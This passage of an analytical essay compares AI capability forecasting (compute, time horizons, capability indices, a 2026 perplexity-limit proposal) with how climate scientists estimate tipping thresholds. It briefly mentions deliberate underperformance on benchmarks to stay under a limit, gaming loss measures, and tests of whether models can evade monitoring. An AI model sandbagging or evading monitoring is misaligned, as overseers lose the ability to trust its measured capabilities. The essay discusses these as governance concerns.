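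Better tools, such as a web browser, can add to these gains. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that greater capability comes from bigger pretraining runs, even as companies were turning to other methods.

OpenAI's models show roughly how large these gains are. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 predict text almost equally well, which suggests that their pretraining was about equally good, but o3 scores 18 points higher on Epoch AI's index. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and it scored 11 points higher. At that rough rate of 11 points per OOM, o3's lead over GPT-4o is worth about 1.6 OOM, or a fortyfold increase in effective compute.

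That figure is very uncertain. If we take opposite ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, an OOM could add anywhere from 5 to 19 points, and o3's lead could be anywhere from roughly tenfold to more than five-thousandfold. This exaggerates the uncertainty, since both scores are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in methods, so an OOM of compute alone may add less than 11 points. o3's RL also used some physical compute of its own.

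A forecaster in 2023 might have expected some capability at 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, given the other methods of the time. If RL is worth a factor of 40 in pretraining compute, the capability arrives at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the forecaster was right about pretraining. RL has shifted the pretraining threshold, much as deforestation shifts the warming threshold for the Amazon.

The forecaster could instead count RL as algorithmic efficiency, in which case the threshold stays at 10^27 effective FLOP and the path jumps upwards. Both methods give the same date, but a forecaster who lowers the threshold for RL and also includes RL in efficiency growth counts the same gain twice.

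The compute a model uses to answer is harder to fit into either method because users pay for it with every task. A company willing to spend $10,000 on a single problem may get a capability years before it is cheap enough for everyday use.

### Time horizons and capability indices

Some researchers measure what models can do instead of using compute as the scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. This is the time a human expert would need for a task that a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. At 50%, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert a working day, although the model may finish in minutes.

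Unlike test scores, hours have a fixed meaning, but the tasks used to measure time horizons differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks also tend to require more specialist knowledge and harder problem-solving. A rise in the time horizon therefore reflects several abilities.

A model's time horizon can also exceed what the tasks can measure. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of its tasks, according to an article on 53AI. The climate equivalent would be a thermometer that couldn't measure warming above 2 °C when scientists were starting to worry about 3 °C.

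METR first estimated that time horizons double about every seven months, but its later figures for recent models were closer to three and a half months. Going from 16 hours to 160, or about a month of full-time work, would take just under two years at the first rate and just under one year at the second.

The ECI draws on a wider range of tests. It combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The method, called item response theory, also lets psychologists compare people who sat different exams, and the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that it can place a model that has taken only some of the tests. In a simple version, a model of ability $\theta$ has this expected score on a benchmark of difficulty $d$:

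$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

The constant $a$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher and 88% when two units higher.

Epoch AI fixes its index at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Anders Celsius based his temperature scale on the freezing and boiling points of water. Physicists can show that the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal without assuming anything about how ice sheets respond. Equal steps on the index, however, depend on the curve assumed in fitting the data, and another curve that fitted about as well could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

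Scores also shift as Epoch AI updates the index. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in one Epoch dataset and 154.0 in another. That 0.9-point difference equals more than three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

The index is still useful for following progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence if the tests share a bias, for instance towards the mathematics and programming that developers emphasise in RL.

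An index or a time horizon measures an outcome of AI development, whereas compute is one of its causes. This difference need not matter for a forecast, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. It matters more to someone who wants to control the outcome, because they would have to act on a cause such as compute rather than on a measurement.

### The perplexity proposal

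In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a scale that lies between compute and test scores. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure and use it to inform common safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

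Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which falls as the model's predictions improve.

A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and Pachocki thinks modern AI's intelligence comes from training ever better compressors. On this view, RL and other techniques mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the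 idea of common limits and called Pachocki's article the most important thing the company had published in a while.

OpenAI also released the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own source code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on how OpenAI built that model, the company's staff like this test because the code has never been public, so a model cannot have memorised it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

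Perplexity has two advantages over effective compute. It reflects both added compute and better pretraining methods, so forecasters don't have to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed. It is also measured separately from the capability they want to predict, much as temperature is measured separately from ice loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for a related reason, which is that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

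Perplexity does not show where any thresholds lie, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. The article also raises two objections to the measure. Perplexity covers only pretraining, and it varies with the test data and with how each model divides text into pieces, which makes comparisons between companies difficult. The article also notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2.

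Low perplexity does not guarantee correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.4 on the other two, so it is right 80% of the time. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions but only 0.001 on the tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but its average loss is higher, at 0.70 against 0.59, because a confident mistake adds so much to the loss.

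Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

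The main one is that loss takes no account of RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A safety limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum, and a safety limit needs a maximum.

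Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

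Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the time before the next limit finding better ways to train models.

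Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would not limit, by predicting the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with public parameters from their log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the overall trend for the best public models (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

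Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, making the cap less effective. The study weakens one complaint about OpenAI's data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, had suggested that a test on source code might make recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them on more code. In Ivanov's data, perplexity on code, web text and other material gave much the same result.

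Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against basing a limit on perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against tracking perplexity. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 includes the gain from the arrival of reasoning models, which may have been partly a one-off. After February 2026, loss and capability were both improving quickly.

Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures can also be misleading, because a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could train a model to do badly on benchmarks, much as it could make its loss look worse. Kaplan's proposal to place outside auditors inside AI companies would help with both kinds of cheating.

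### What a degree has that the AI scales lack

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature whichever country emits it, and every ice sheet responds to the same overall warming. AI has no such shared quantity. Each developer has its own training compute, methods and loss, so a statement that "AI" has reached 10^27 effective FLOP describes only the leading developer, and outsiders may not know which one that is.

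AI forecasters also lack a unit defined independently of any particular method or test. A climate scientist can give a threshold as "3 °C above pre-industrial" without further detail, at least for an ice sheet. An equally definite AI threshold would have to be something like "10^28 FLOP with the training methods of December 2026, and up to $1,000 of computing per task". A few years later, nobody could check even that threshold directly without training a model of that size by methods that developers had since abandoned.

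## How climate scientists put probabilities on warming thresholds

There is only one Greenland ice sheet, so scientists can't measure how often it would collapse at different temperatures. They have to estimate its threshold from several models that disagree and some geological evidence, and judge how much weight each deserves. Some researchers have asked many specialists for probabilities, while others have read the literature and chosen a range themselves. A few have tried to calculate a tipping date directly from measurements.

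### Asking experts for probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) surveyed 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006 for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. Each scientist worked through an interactive computer questionnaire alone. The scientists chose which events to comment on, and the researchers encouraged them to keep to their own fields.

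The questionnaire defined each event by its end state, so that everyone would be judging the same thing. Of its seven events, the experts considered two more speculative, and the main results cover the other five:

| Event | End state | Experts who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AMOC reorganisation | Water permanently stops sinking in the Labrador Sea, and the deep flow over the Greenland–Scotland ridge falls by at least 80% | 16 |
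| Greenland melt | The island is largely free of ice | 13 |
| West Antarctic collapse | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago | 14 |
| Amazon dieback | At least half the rainforest becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 |
| El Niño shift | The average state of the Pacific moves towards El Niño conditions | 10 |

Deforestation lowers the Amazon's warming threshold, so the experts had to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest. Their answers apply only if clearing stays within that limit.

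The experts gave probabilities for three corridors of warming through 2200, relative to 2000: below 2 °C, 2–4 °C and above 4 °C. About 0.6 °C of warming had occurred by 2000, so the middle corridor corresponds to roughly 2.6–4.6 °C above pre-industrial levels.

Because ice sheets take so long to melt, the questions were about triggering each event, not completing it. Triggering is harder to observe, and the experts also had to make their own assumptions about temperatures after 2200. An expert who expected the world to cool again might reasonably assign a lower probability to triggering the melting of Greenland's ice sheet. One expert thought this melting would probably still be avoidable in 2200, however warm the world became.

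Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities, leaving 43. Some who declined for a particular event said that the models were inconclusive or the event too remote. Others thought the event wouldn't be dangerous. Two said this of the AMOC, because they expected overall warming to outweigh the local cooling. If those who found the evidence too thin dropped out, the remaining answers probably understate how uncertain the field was.

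### Lower and upper probabilities

Kriegler and colleagues asked each expert for a lower and an upper probability rather than a single value. Answers in this form are known as imprecise probabilities.

The lower and upper probabilities correspond to the prices at which an expert would buy and sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the AMOC tips. Someone with a single probability of 0.3 would buy the ticket for anything below 30 cents and sell it for anything above. An expert with a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6 would pay at most 20 cents, sell for no less than 60 cents, and not trade at prices in between. Answers of 0 and 1 represent complete ignorance, and an expert who gave them would never trade.

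The alternative of putting a probability distribution over the probability itself would not affect how someone should bet. Someone who considers 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely to be the right probability should bet exactly like someone who is sure of 0.4, because only the average affects the expected payoff. The gap between a buying and a selling price does affect the bets, so Kriegler and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of doubt, which they call ambiguity.

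In the questionnaire, each expert first said whether triggering or not triggering was more likely, then crossed out verbal labels that didn't fit their beliefs, and finally gave cautious lower and upper bounds on the probability. The software checked the answers for contradictions. The researchers later sent everyone the anonymised results and invited revisions, but did not push for a consensus.

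*Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, by the philosophers Lam and Majszak, describes two further precautions. The questionnaire asked experts to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work, which was meant to widen their ranges and so reduce overconfidence. It also used negative wording in questions about triggering, to reduce the influence of the experts' existing ideas. Lam and Majszak point out that such measures mostly replace one bias with another, in this case overconfidence with caution. Some of the width of the resulting intervals may therefore come from the questionnaire.

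### Combining the answers

The researchers had no track records to help them decide how much weight to give each expert. For each event, they used only the "core" experts, mostly those who had rated their own expertise on it highest, and averaged the lower and upper probabilities separately. To allow for uncertainty about the weights, they then repeated the calculation, letting each expert's weight differ from an equal share by up to 50% or up to 100%. For the lower bound, they used the permitted weights that gave the smallest result.

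Suppose four experts give lower probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pooled lower bound is 0.25. If each weight can vary by 50%, the two least worried experts get a weight of 0.375 each and the other two get 0.125 each, so the bound falls to 0.15. In the most cautious version, each weight can vary by 100%, so the two least worried experts get 0.5 each, the other two get none, and the bound falls to 0.05.

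The individual intervals were wide, with a third covering at least half the range from 0 to 1. Among core experts the share was 38%, so greater expertise did not bring narrower intervals. Part of the width may reflect the corridors, since an expert could have based the lower bound on the cool edge and the upper bound on the warm edge.

Even so, with one exception, every expert's probability bounds stayed level or rose from each warming corridor to the next warmer one. For warming above 4 °C, most experts gave each event a lower bound of at least 0.1, and for Greenland and the Amazon most gave at least 0.5. Some experts' upper bounds for Greenland reached 0.9 even in the coolest corridor.

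Kriegler and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, using the experts' views on how one event would affect another:

| Warming above the year 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, weights free to vary by 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The paper's abstract gives the lower bounds, 0.16 and 0.56. The 0.16 is the lower bound for medium warming, not the experts' best estimate. The matching upper bound is 1, so the pooled probability lies somewhere between 16% and certainty. Even this wide range rules out treating these events as remote. For comparison, economists' damage estimates at the time included a 1.2% chance of losing a quarter of world output at 2.5 °C of warming. The comparison is loose because nobody knew how much economic damage the tipping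 events would do.

These results give lower and upper bounds on the cumulative probability of tipping in three broad temperature bands. They don't show how the probability changes within a band, so they fall some way short of a full threshold distribution. An analyst who wants the probability of tipping at 2.6 °C above pre-industrial levels, which is on the boundary between two bands, has to add their own assumptions.

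### Who volunteered, and what the questions suggested

Participation was voluntary, so the survey may have attracted scientists who were unusually worried about tipping points. Kriegler and colleagues published the list of participants so that readers could judge this. They also argued that the spread of answers did not suggest a like-minded group. This only partly addresses the concern, because a group can disagree widely and still be more worried on average than the scientists who did not take part.

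In a 2007 paper, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues reported on face-to-face interviews with 12 AMOC specialists, a method that Kriegler and colleagues call the gold standard for this kind of work. Those who considered a shutdown possible put its probability by 2100 at 0–0.2 for low warming, 0–0.6 for medium warming and 0.05–0.95 for high warming. This similar pattern gives Kriegler's survey a little support, though five of the 12 specialists took part in both studies.

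The other worry is availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely because it has just come to mind. Merely asking about the collapse of an ice sheet might lead an expert to give it some probability. According to Kriegler and colleagues, the lower bound reduces this problem, because an expert can show concern with a positive upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. Experts used this option in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. This is good evidence that the questions did not force experts to give positive answers. It doesn't rule out that availability bias influenced the positive lower bounds, which were the great majority for high warming.

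### Reading the literature instead

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), the reassessment that Tandon reported on, relies on a literature review by its ten authors rather than a survey of outside experts. Armstrong McKay, Staal and their colleagues collected studies published since the 2008 list of tipping elements, including observations, simulations and evidence from past climates. For each candidate, they extracted the evidence for a self-sustaining feedback and a temperature threshold, then chose the numbers using what they call subjective expert judgement.

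The result was a list of nine global "core" elements and seven regional ones. Each has a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum for its threshold, in degrees above pre-industrial levels, along with a confidence level that depends on how robust the evidence is and how well the studies agree. These are some of the rows:

| Element | Minimum (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Maximum (°C) | Confidence in threshold |
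|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | High |
| Low-latitude coral reefs | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | High |
| Barents Sea ice | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Low |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | Low |
| AMOC | 1.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 | Low |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | High |

For the Greenland ice sheet, for example, the team estimated a threshold of 1.5 °C, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C, based on models and evidence from the past. The threshold was about 1.6 °C in one model, with a range of 0.8 to 3.2 °C, about 1.5 °C in another, and 2.7 °C in a third. In a fourth, there was no threshold for complete collapse, but some ice loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5 °C. The team also considered the ice sheet's probable collapse around 400,000 years ago, at more than 1.5 °C of warming. It didn't use a formula to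 get its estimate from these studies, and another team could reasonably have chosen 2 °C.

The estimate for the AMOC rests on much less evidence. The AMOC collapsed in three runs of one climate model, at 1.4 to 1.9 °C, and in two runs of another, at 2.2 to 2.5 °C. In the other models of the last two generations, it declined gradually. Armstrong McKay and colleagues suspected that these models make the AMOC too stable, partly because they leave out the rapid melting of Greenland. The minimum of 1.4 °C in the table matches the lowest temperature at which the AMOC collapsed in any of those runs.

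In this table, the range shows how far apart the plausible values are and the confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, so a narrow range can have low confidence. The range for Barents Sea ice is only 0.2 °C wide but has low confidence, because the threshold comes from two models that happened to agree. The range for Arctic winter sea ice is more than 4 °C wide but has high confidence.

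The revisions since 2008 are a reason to be cautious about threshold ranges that look precise. In 2008, the West Antarctic ice sheet and the AMOC both had a range of 3.5 to 5.5 °C. Fourteen years later, West Antarctica's range was 1 to 3 °C, which doesn't overlap with the old one. The AMOC's new range contains the old one and is more than three times as wide.

### Three numbers without percentiles

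The team did not define the minimum, best estimate and maximum as percentiles of a probability distribution. They call tipping "possible" above the minimum and "likely" above the best estimate. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If the best estimate is the median, however, the probability of tipping at that level of warming is only 50%.

The choice of interpretation can change a forecast considerably. Take the AMOC threshold estimates of 1.4, 4.0 and 8.0 °C, and warming of 2.6 °C, the central projection for current policies. If 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C are hard limits, and the probability density rises linearly to a peak at 4.0 °C and then falls linearly, the chance that the threshold lies at or below 2.6 °C is 8%. If 1.4 °C is instead the 10th percentile and 4.0 °C is the median, with the cumulative probability rising linearly between them, the chance is 28%.

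Anyone who wants a probability curve therefore has to add an assumption, as Deutloff and colleagues did when they fitted distributions to these estimates. The original team may have been right not to assign percentiles. Doing so would have implied that their judgement could be checked in a way the evidence doesn't allow, which was roughly Bathiany's objection to treating their coloured bars as statistics. But people can still use the undefined numbers as percentiles, and different users will pick different ones.

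### Whether a system can tip, and where

A part of the climate system might not have a tipping point at all, and a range of threshold temperatures cannot represent that possibility. In the Earth system chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, Armstrong McKay and colleagues first rate their confidence that a system can tip under plausible conditions over the coming centuries to millennia. They judge separately where the threshold lies and whether the world will cross it.

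High confidence requires several independent lines of evidence for a self-sustaining feedback, clear precedents in past climates, and consistent tipping across simple and complex models. Medium confidence also requires several lines of evidence that agree, but the timing or strength of the feedback is uncertain and only some models show tipping. Confidence is low when there is only one line of evidence or when tipping occurs only under narrow assumptions. Systems can also be rated "unclear" or "not a tipping system".

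In terms of probability, the separation looks like this:

$$P(\text{tips by } x) = P(\text{can tip}) \times P(\text{threshold} \le x \mid \text{can tip})$$

Suppose a scientist is 80% sure that the AMOC can tip, and thinks that if it can, there is a 30% chance that its threshold lies below 3 °C. Multiplying these gives a 24% probability that 3 °C of warming would trigger a collapse. Her cumulative curve never goes above 80%, because she sees a 20% chance that there is no threshold to cross. The report's ratings are in words, so applying this formula to them requires first turning "medium confidence" into a number.

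Confidence is high for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and medium for the AMOC. Sea ice shows why the first question, whether a system can tip at all, needs its own answer. The 2022 table gives Arctic winter sea ice a threshold with high confidence, but the 2025 report considers it unclear whether this ice can tip. Barents Sea ice, which has the narrowest range in the table, is now rated as not a tipping system, though with low confidence. Probability curves based on the 2022 numbers would have given precise forecasts of two events that may be impossible.

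Greenland's threshold range widened in 2025 from 0.8–3.0 °C to 0.8–3.4 °C, though its rating did not change. The range widened mainly because of one new modelling study, which found that the ice sheet would melt almost completely at 3.2 to 3.4 °C of warming. It seems to have grown just enough to include that result. A probability interval usually narrows as evidence accumulates, but a range that has to cover every credible study can only stay the same or widen until somebody decides a study is wrong.

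The report treats West Antarctica differently. Its range had been 1 to 3 °C, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues now think 1 °C may be too high to be safe in the long term. They say the true lower limit is hard to determine and recommend 0.5 °C as a precaution. The 0.5 °C figure is advice about how much risk to take, so it would be wrong to use it in a threshold distribution as another estimate of where the ice sheet tips.

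### Calculating a date from warning signs

Climate scientists can rely less on expert judgement by using the early-warning signs of a fold. If a system's fluctuations grow according to a known formula as it approaches the fold, they can extrapolate that growth to estimate when the stable state will disappear.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did this for the AMOC in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). Continuous measurements of the current began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They took the temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, which the AMOC helps to warm, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming.

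Near a fold, with random disturbances of constant strength, the distance $d$ from the current forcing to the critical level is related to the variance $V$ of the fluctuations by

$$d \propto \frac{1}{V^2}$$

If the forcing moves towards the critical level at a steady pace, $1/V^2$ falls in a straight line and the system tips when it reaches zero. If the variance doubles over 75 years, $1/V^2$ falls to a quarter of its starting value and will reach zero 25 years later.

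The Ditlevsens used this kind of extrapolation and got a tipping date of 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole model to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. They checked that the model fitted the record well and ran 1,000 simulations of the model to estimate the uncertainty.

The interval covers the uncertainty within the model but not the choices made in setting it up. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average temperature once instead of twice, the central date moved 58 years later to 2123, outside the original interval, and the new interval was 2075–2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because that best matched other estimates of the AMOC's strength.

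The method also produces a date rather than a threshold temperature. It leaves the driving variable unspecified and assumes that it keeps changing at the same rate, so the date depends on both the threshold and the path towards it. A forecaster who has a threshold of 3 °C can work out when the world would cross it under strong or weak climate policies. Forecasters can't adjust the 2065 date in this way because the calculation doesn't show how much warming it corresponds to.

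### Dating a collapse that cannot happen

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method and two others on artificial data. They generated 10,000 series from a simple system with no tipping point, adding a downward trend and disturbances that became more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' method predicted a tipping date for every series. A method based on how closely each value resembles the previous one did so for about three-quarters of them, and a method designed to allow for changing disturbances did so for about half.

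The Ditlevsens' method always gives a date because it assumes that the system is approaching a fold. It estimates when the AMOC will tip if it is going to, but does not establish whether it can. Similarly, the 2022 table gives a threshold for ice that may not have one.

Ben-Yami and colleagues then tested the methods on a system that really was approaching a fold. The Ditlevsens' method put the tipping date too early when the system's disturbances became more persistent over time, and too late when the measurements became less noisy over time, as real climate records have. The assumption of steady forcing is also a problem. The warming influence of carbon dioxide has grown roughly in a straight line since 1850, but it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario with rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

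They also objected that a single temperature series is a crude stand-in for an ocean current thousands of kilometres long. They added that the number of measurements has grown enormously since 1850, and that filling the gaps in early records can itself change the variance. Pablo Ortega, a climate scientist at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, told Science Media Centre Spain (2024) that the study was rigorous and that it showed the dating methods are not completely reliable.

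The Ditlevsens had acknowledged that their dates depend on the model being approximately right. The artificial tests don't show that the model is wrong, but they do undermine the 95% interval of 2037 to 2109, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about the date. The AMOC could still collapse soon even if nobody can calculate when, so the criticism isn't reassuring.

Warning signs might be useful as evidence that a system is losing stability, even if they don't show when it will tip. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that the usual statistical signs depended on which period they analysed. They proposed tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, an amount that reached a minimum before the simulated collapse.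 They concluded from this measure that the present AMOC is on its way to tipping.

Other studies disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is approaching a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the claim that it is, while *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) questions whether the current has weakened at all. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the more basic possibility that the collapses in climate models are temporary responses rather than switches between two stable states. The usual warning signs depend on there being a fold bifurcation, a point at which a stable state disappears, so they could mislead if there isn't one.

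More measurements will help, but slowly. According to *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, detecting a decline in the AMOC with 90% confidence would take 29 to 67 years of data from the instruments that have monitored it since 2004, so until some time between 2033 and 2071. The Ditlevsens' central date falls within that period.

### How many judgements there really are

There are fewer independent estimates of tipping risk than published ones. Lam and Majszak found that papers on tipping points and their interactions very often go back to one of the few expert elicitations, such as the one in the 2008 and 2009 papers by Lenton, Kriegler and their colleagues. A 2016 economic study of the case for cutting emissions and a 2021 model of tipping cascades both used that elicitation's results. Each added new calculations but relied on the same experts' answers, which for Greenland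 came from 13 people.

The experts' answers also date from April 2006 or earlier, before scientists sharply lowered their estimate of West Antarctica's threshold. Kriegler and colleagues said at the time that such beliefs are specific to the time they are elicited, and in 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues called a new elicitation "overdue". The cascade study did find that research since 2009 broadly supported the original answers. That is some reassurance about their quality, but the studies that reuse the answers still aren't independent of them.

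The literature reviews also share contributors. Lenton led the 2008 paper, co-wrote the 2022 assessment and reviewed the 2025 chapter, and four of the 2022 assessment's ten authors also worked on that chapter. Some overlap is expected in a small field, and the chapter had dozens of other contributors. Still, the 2025 report's decision to keep Greenland's lower limit at 0.8 °C is weaker evidence for that figure than agreement from a separate group would be.

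Climate models aren't a fully independent check on the experts either, because scientists use judgement to build and adjust the models and then base their judgements partly on the results. Lam and Majszak discuss the risk that this loop leads to overconfidence, especially since modellers have tended to discard runs that behave abruptly. If most models are too stable and experts learn from them, both will underestimate the risk of tipping in the same way.

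Experts can sometimes depart from the model results. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* recounts that the IPCC's 2021 report found no abrupt AMOC collapse this century in any of the latest generation of climate models. The IPCC nevertheless lowered its confidence from high to medium that no collapse would happen. Lam and Majszak trace the change to a study in which a rapid increase in meltwater made a simulated AMOC collapse before it reached its usual threshold. The IPCC gave weight to this one simulation because its mechanism was plausible, whereas a statistical summary of the main set of models would not have lowered its confidence.

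## How AI forecasters put probabilities on compute thresholds

Unlike geologists, who can study earlier collapses of Greenland's ice, AI forecasters have no past case of a machine taking over research. The closest precedents are the human brain, which thinks with a limited amount of computation, and evolution, which produced that brain without a designer. The leading forecast of 2020 relied on comparisons like these. Forecasters have since relied increasingly on the measured abilities of AI systems, but they still have to guess which measurement corresponds to the capability they care about.

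### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She built a probability distribution around each of six "anchors", biological quantities that might approximate the answer, and combined the six distributions.

For three of the anchors, she assumed that the AI would be a neural network that does somewhat more computation than a human brain. She estimated its training compute as

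$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the FLOP the network performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of experience a person has in one second. Cotra started from about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and raised it to 10^16 because she judged human designs to be less efficient than the brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14 if the ratio of computation to parameters is similar to existing networks'. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, where $\alpha$ is about 0.8.

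$H$ is the horizon, or how much experience the network needs before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, but it might take years to score how well a network runs a company. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and divided this range into short, medium and long horizons. With a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and one example per parameter, the formula gives 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^14, or roughly 10^38 FLOP.

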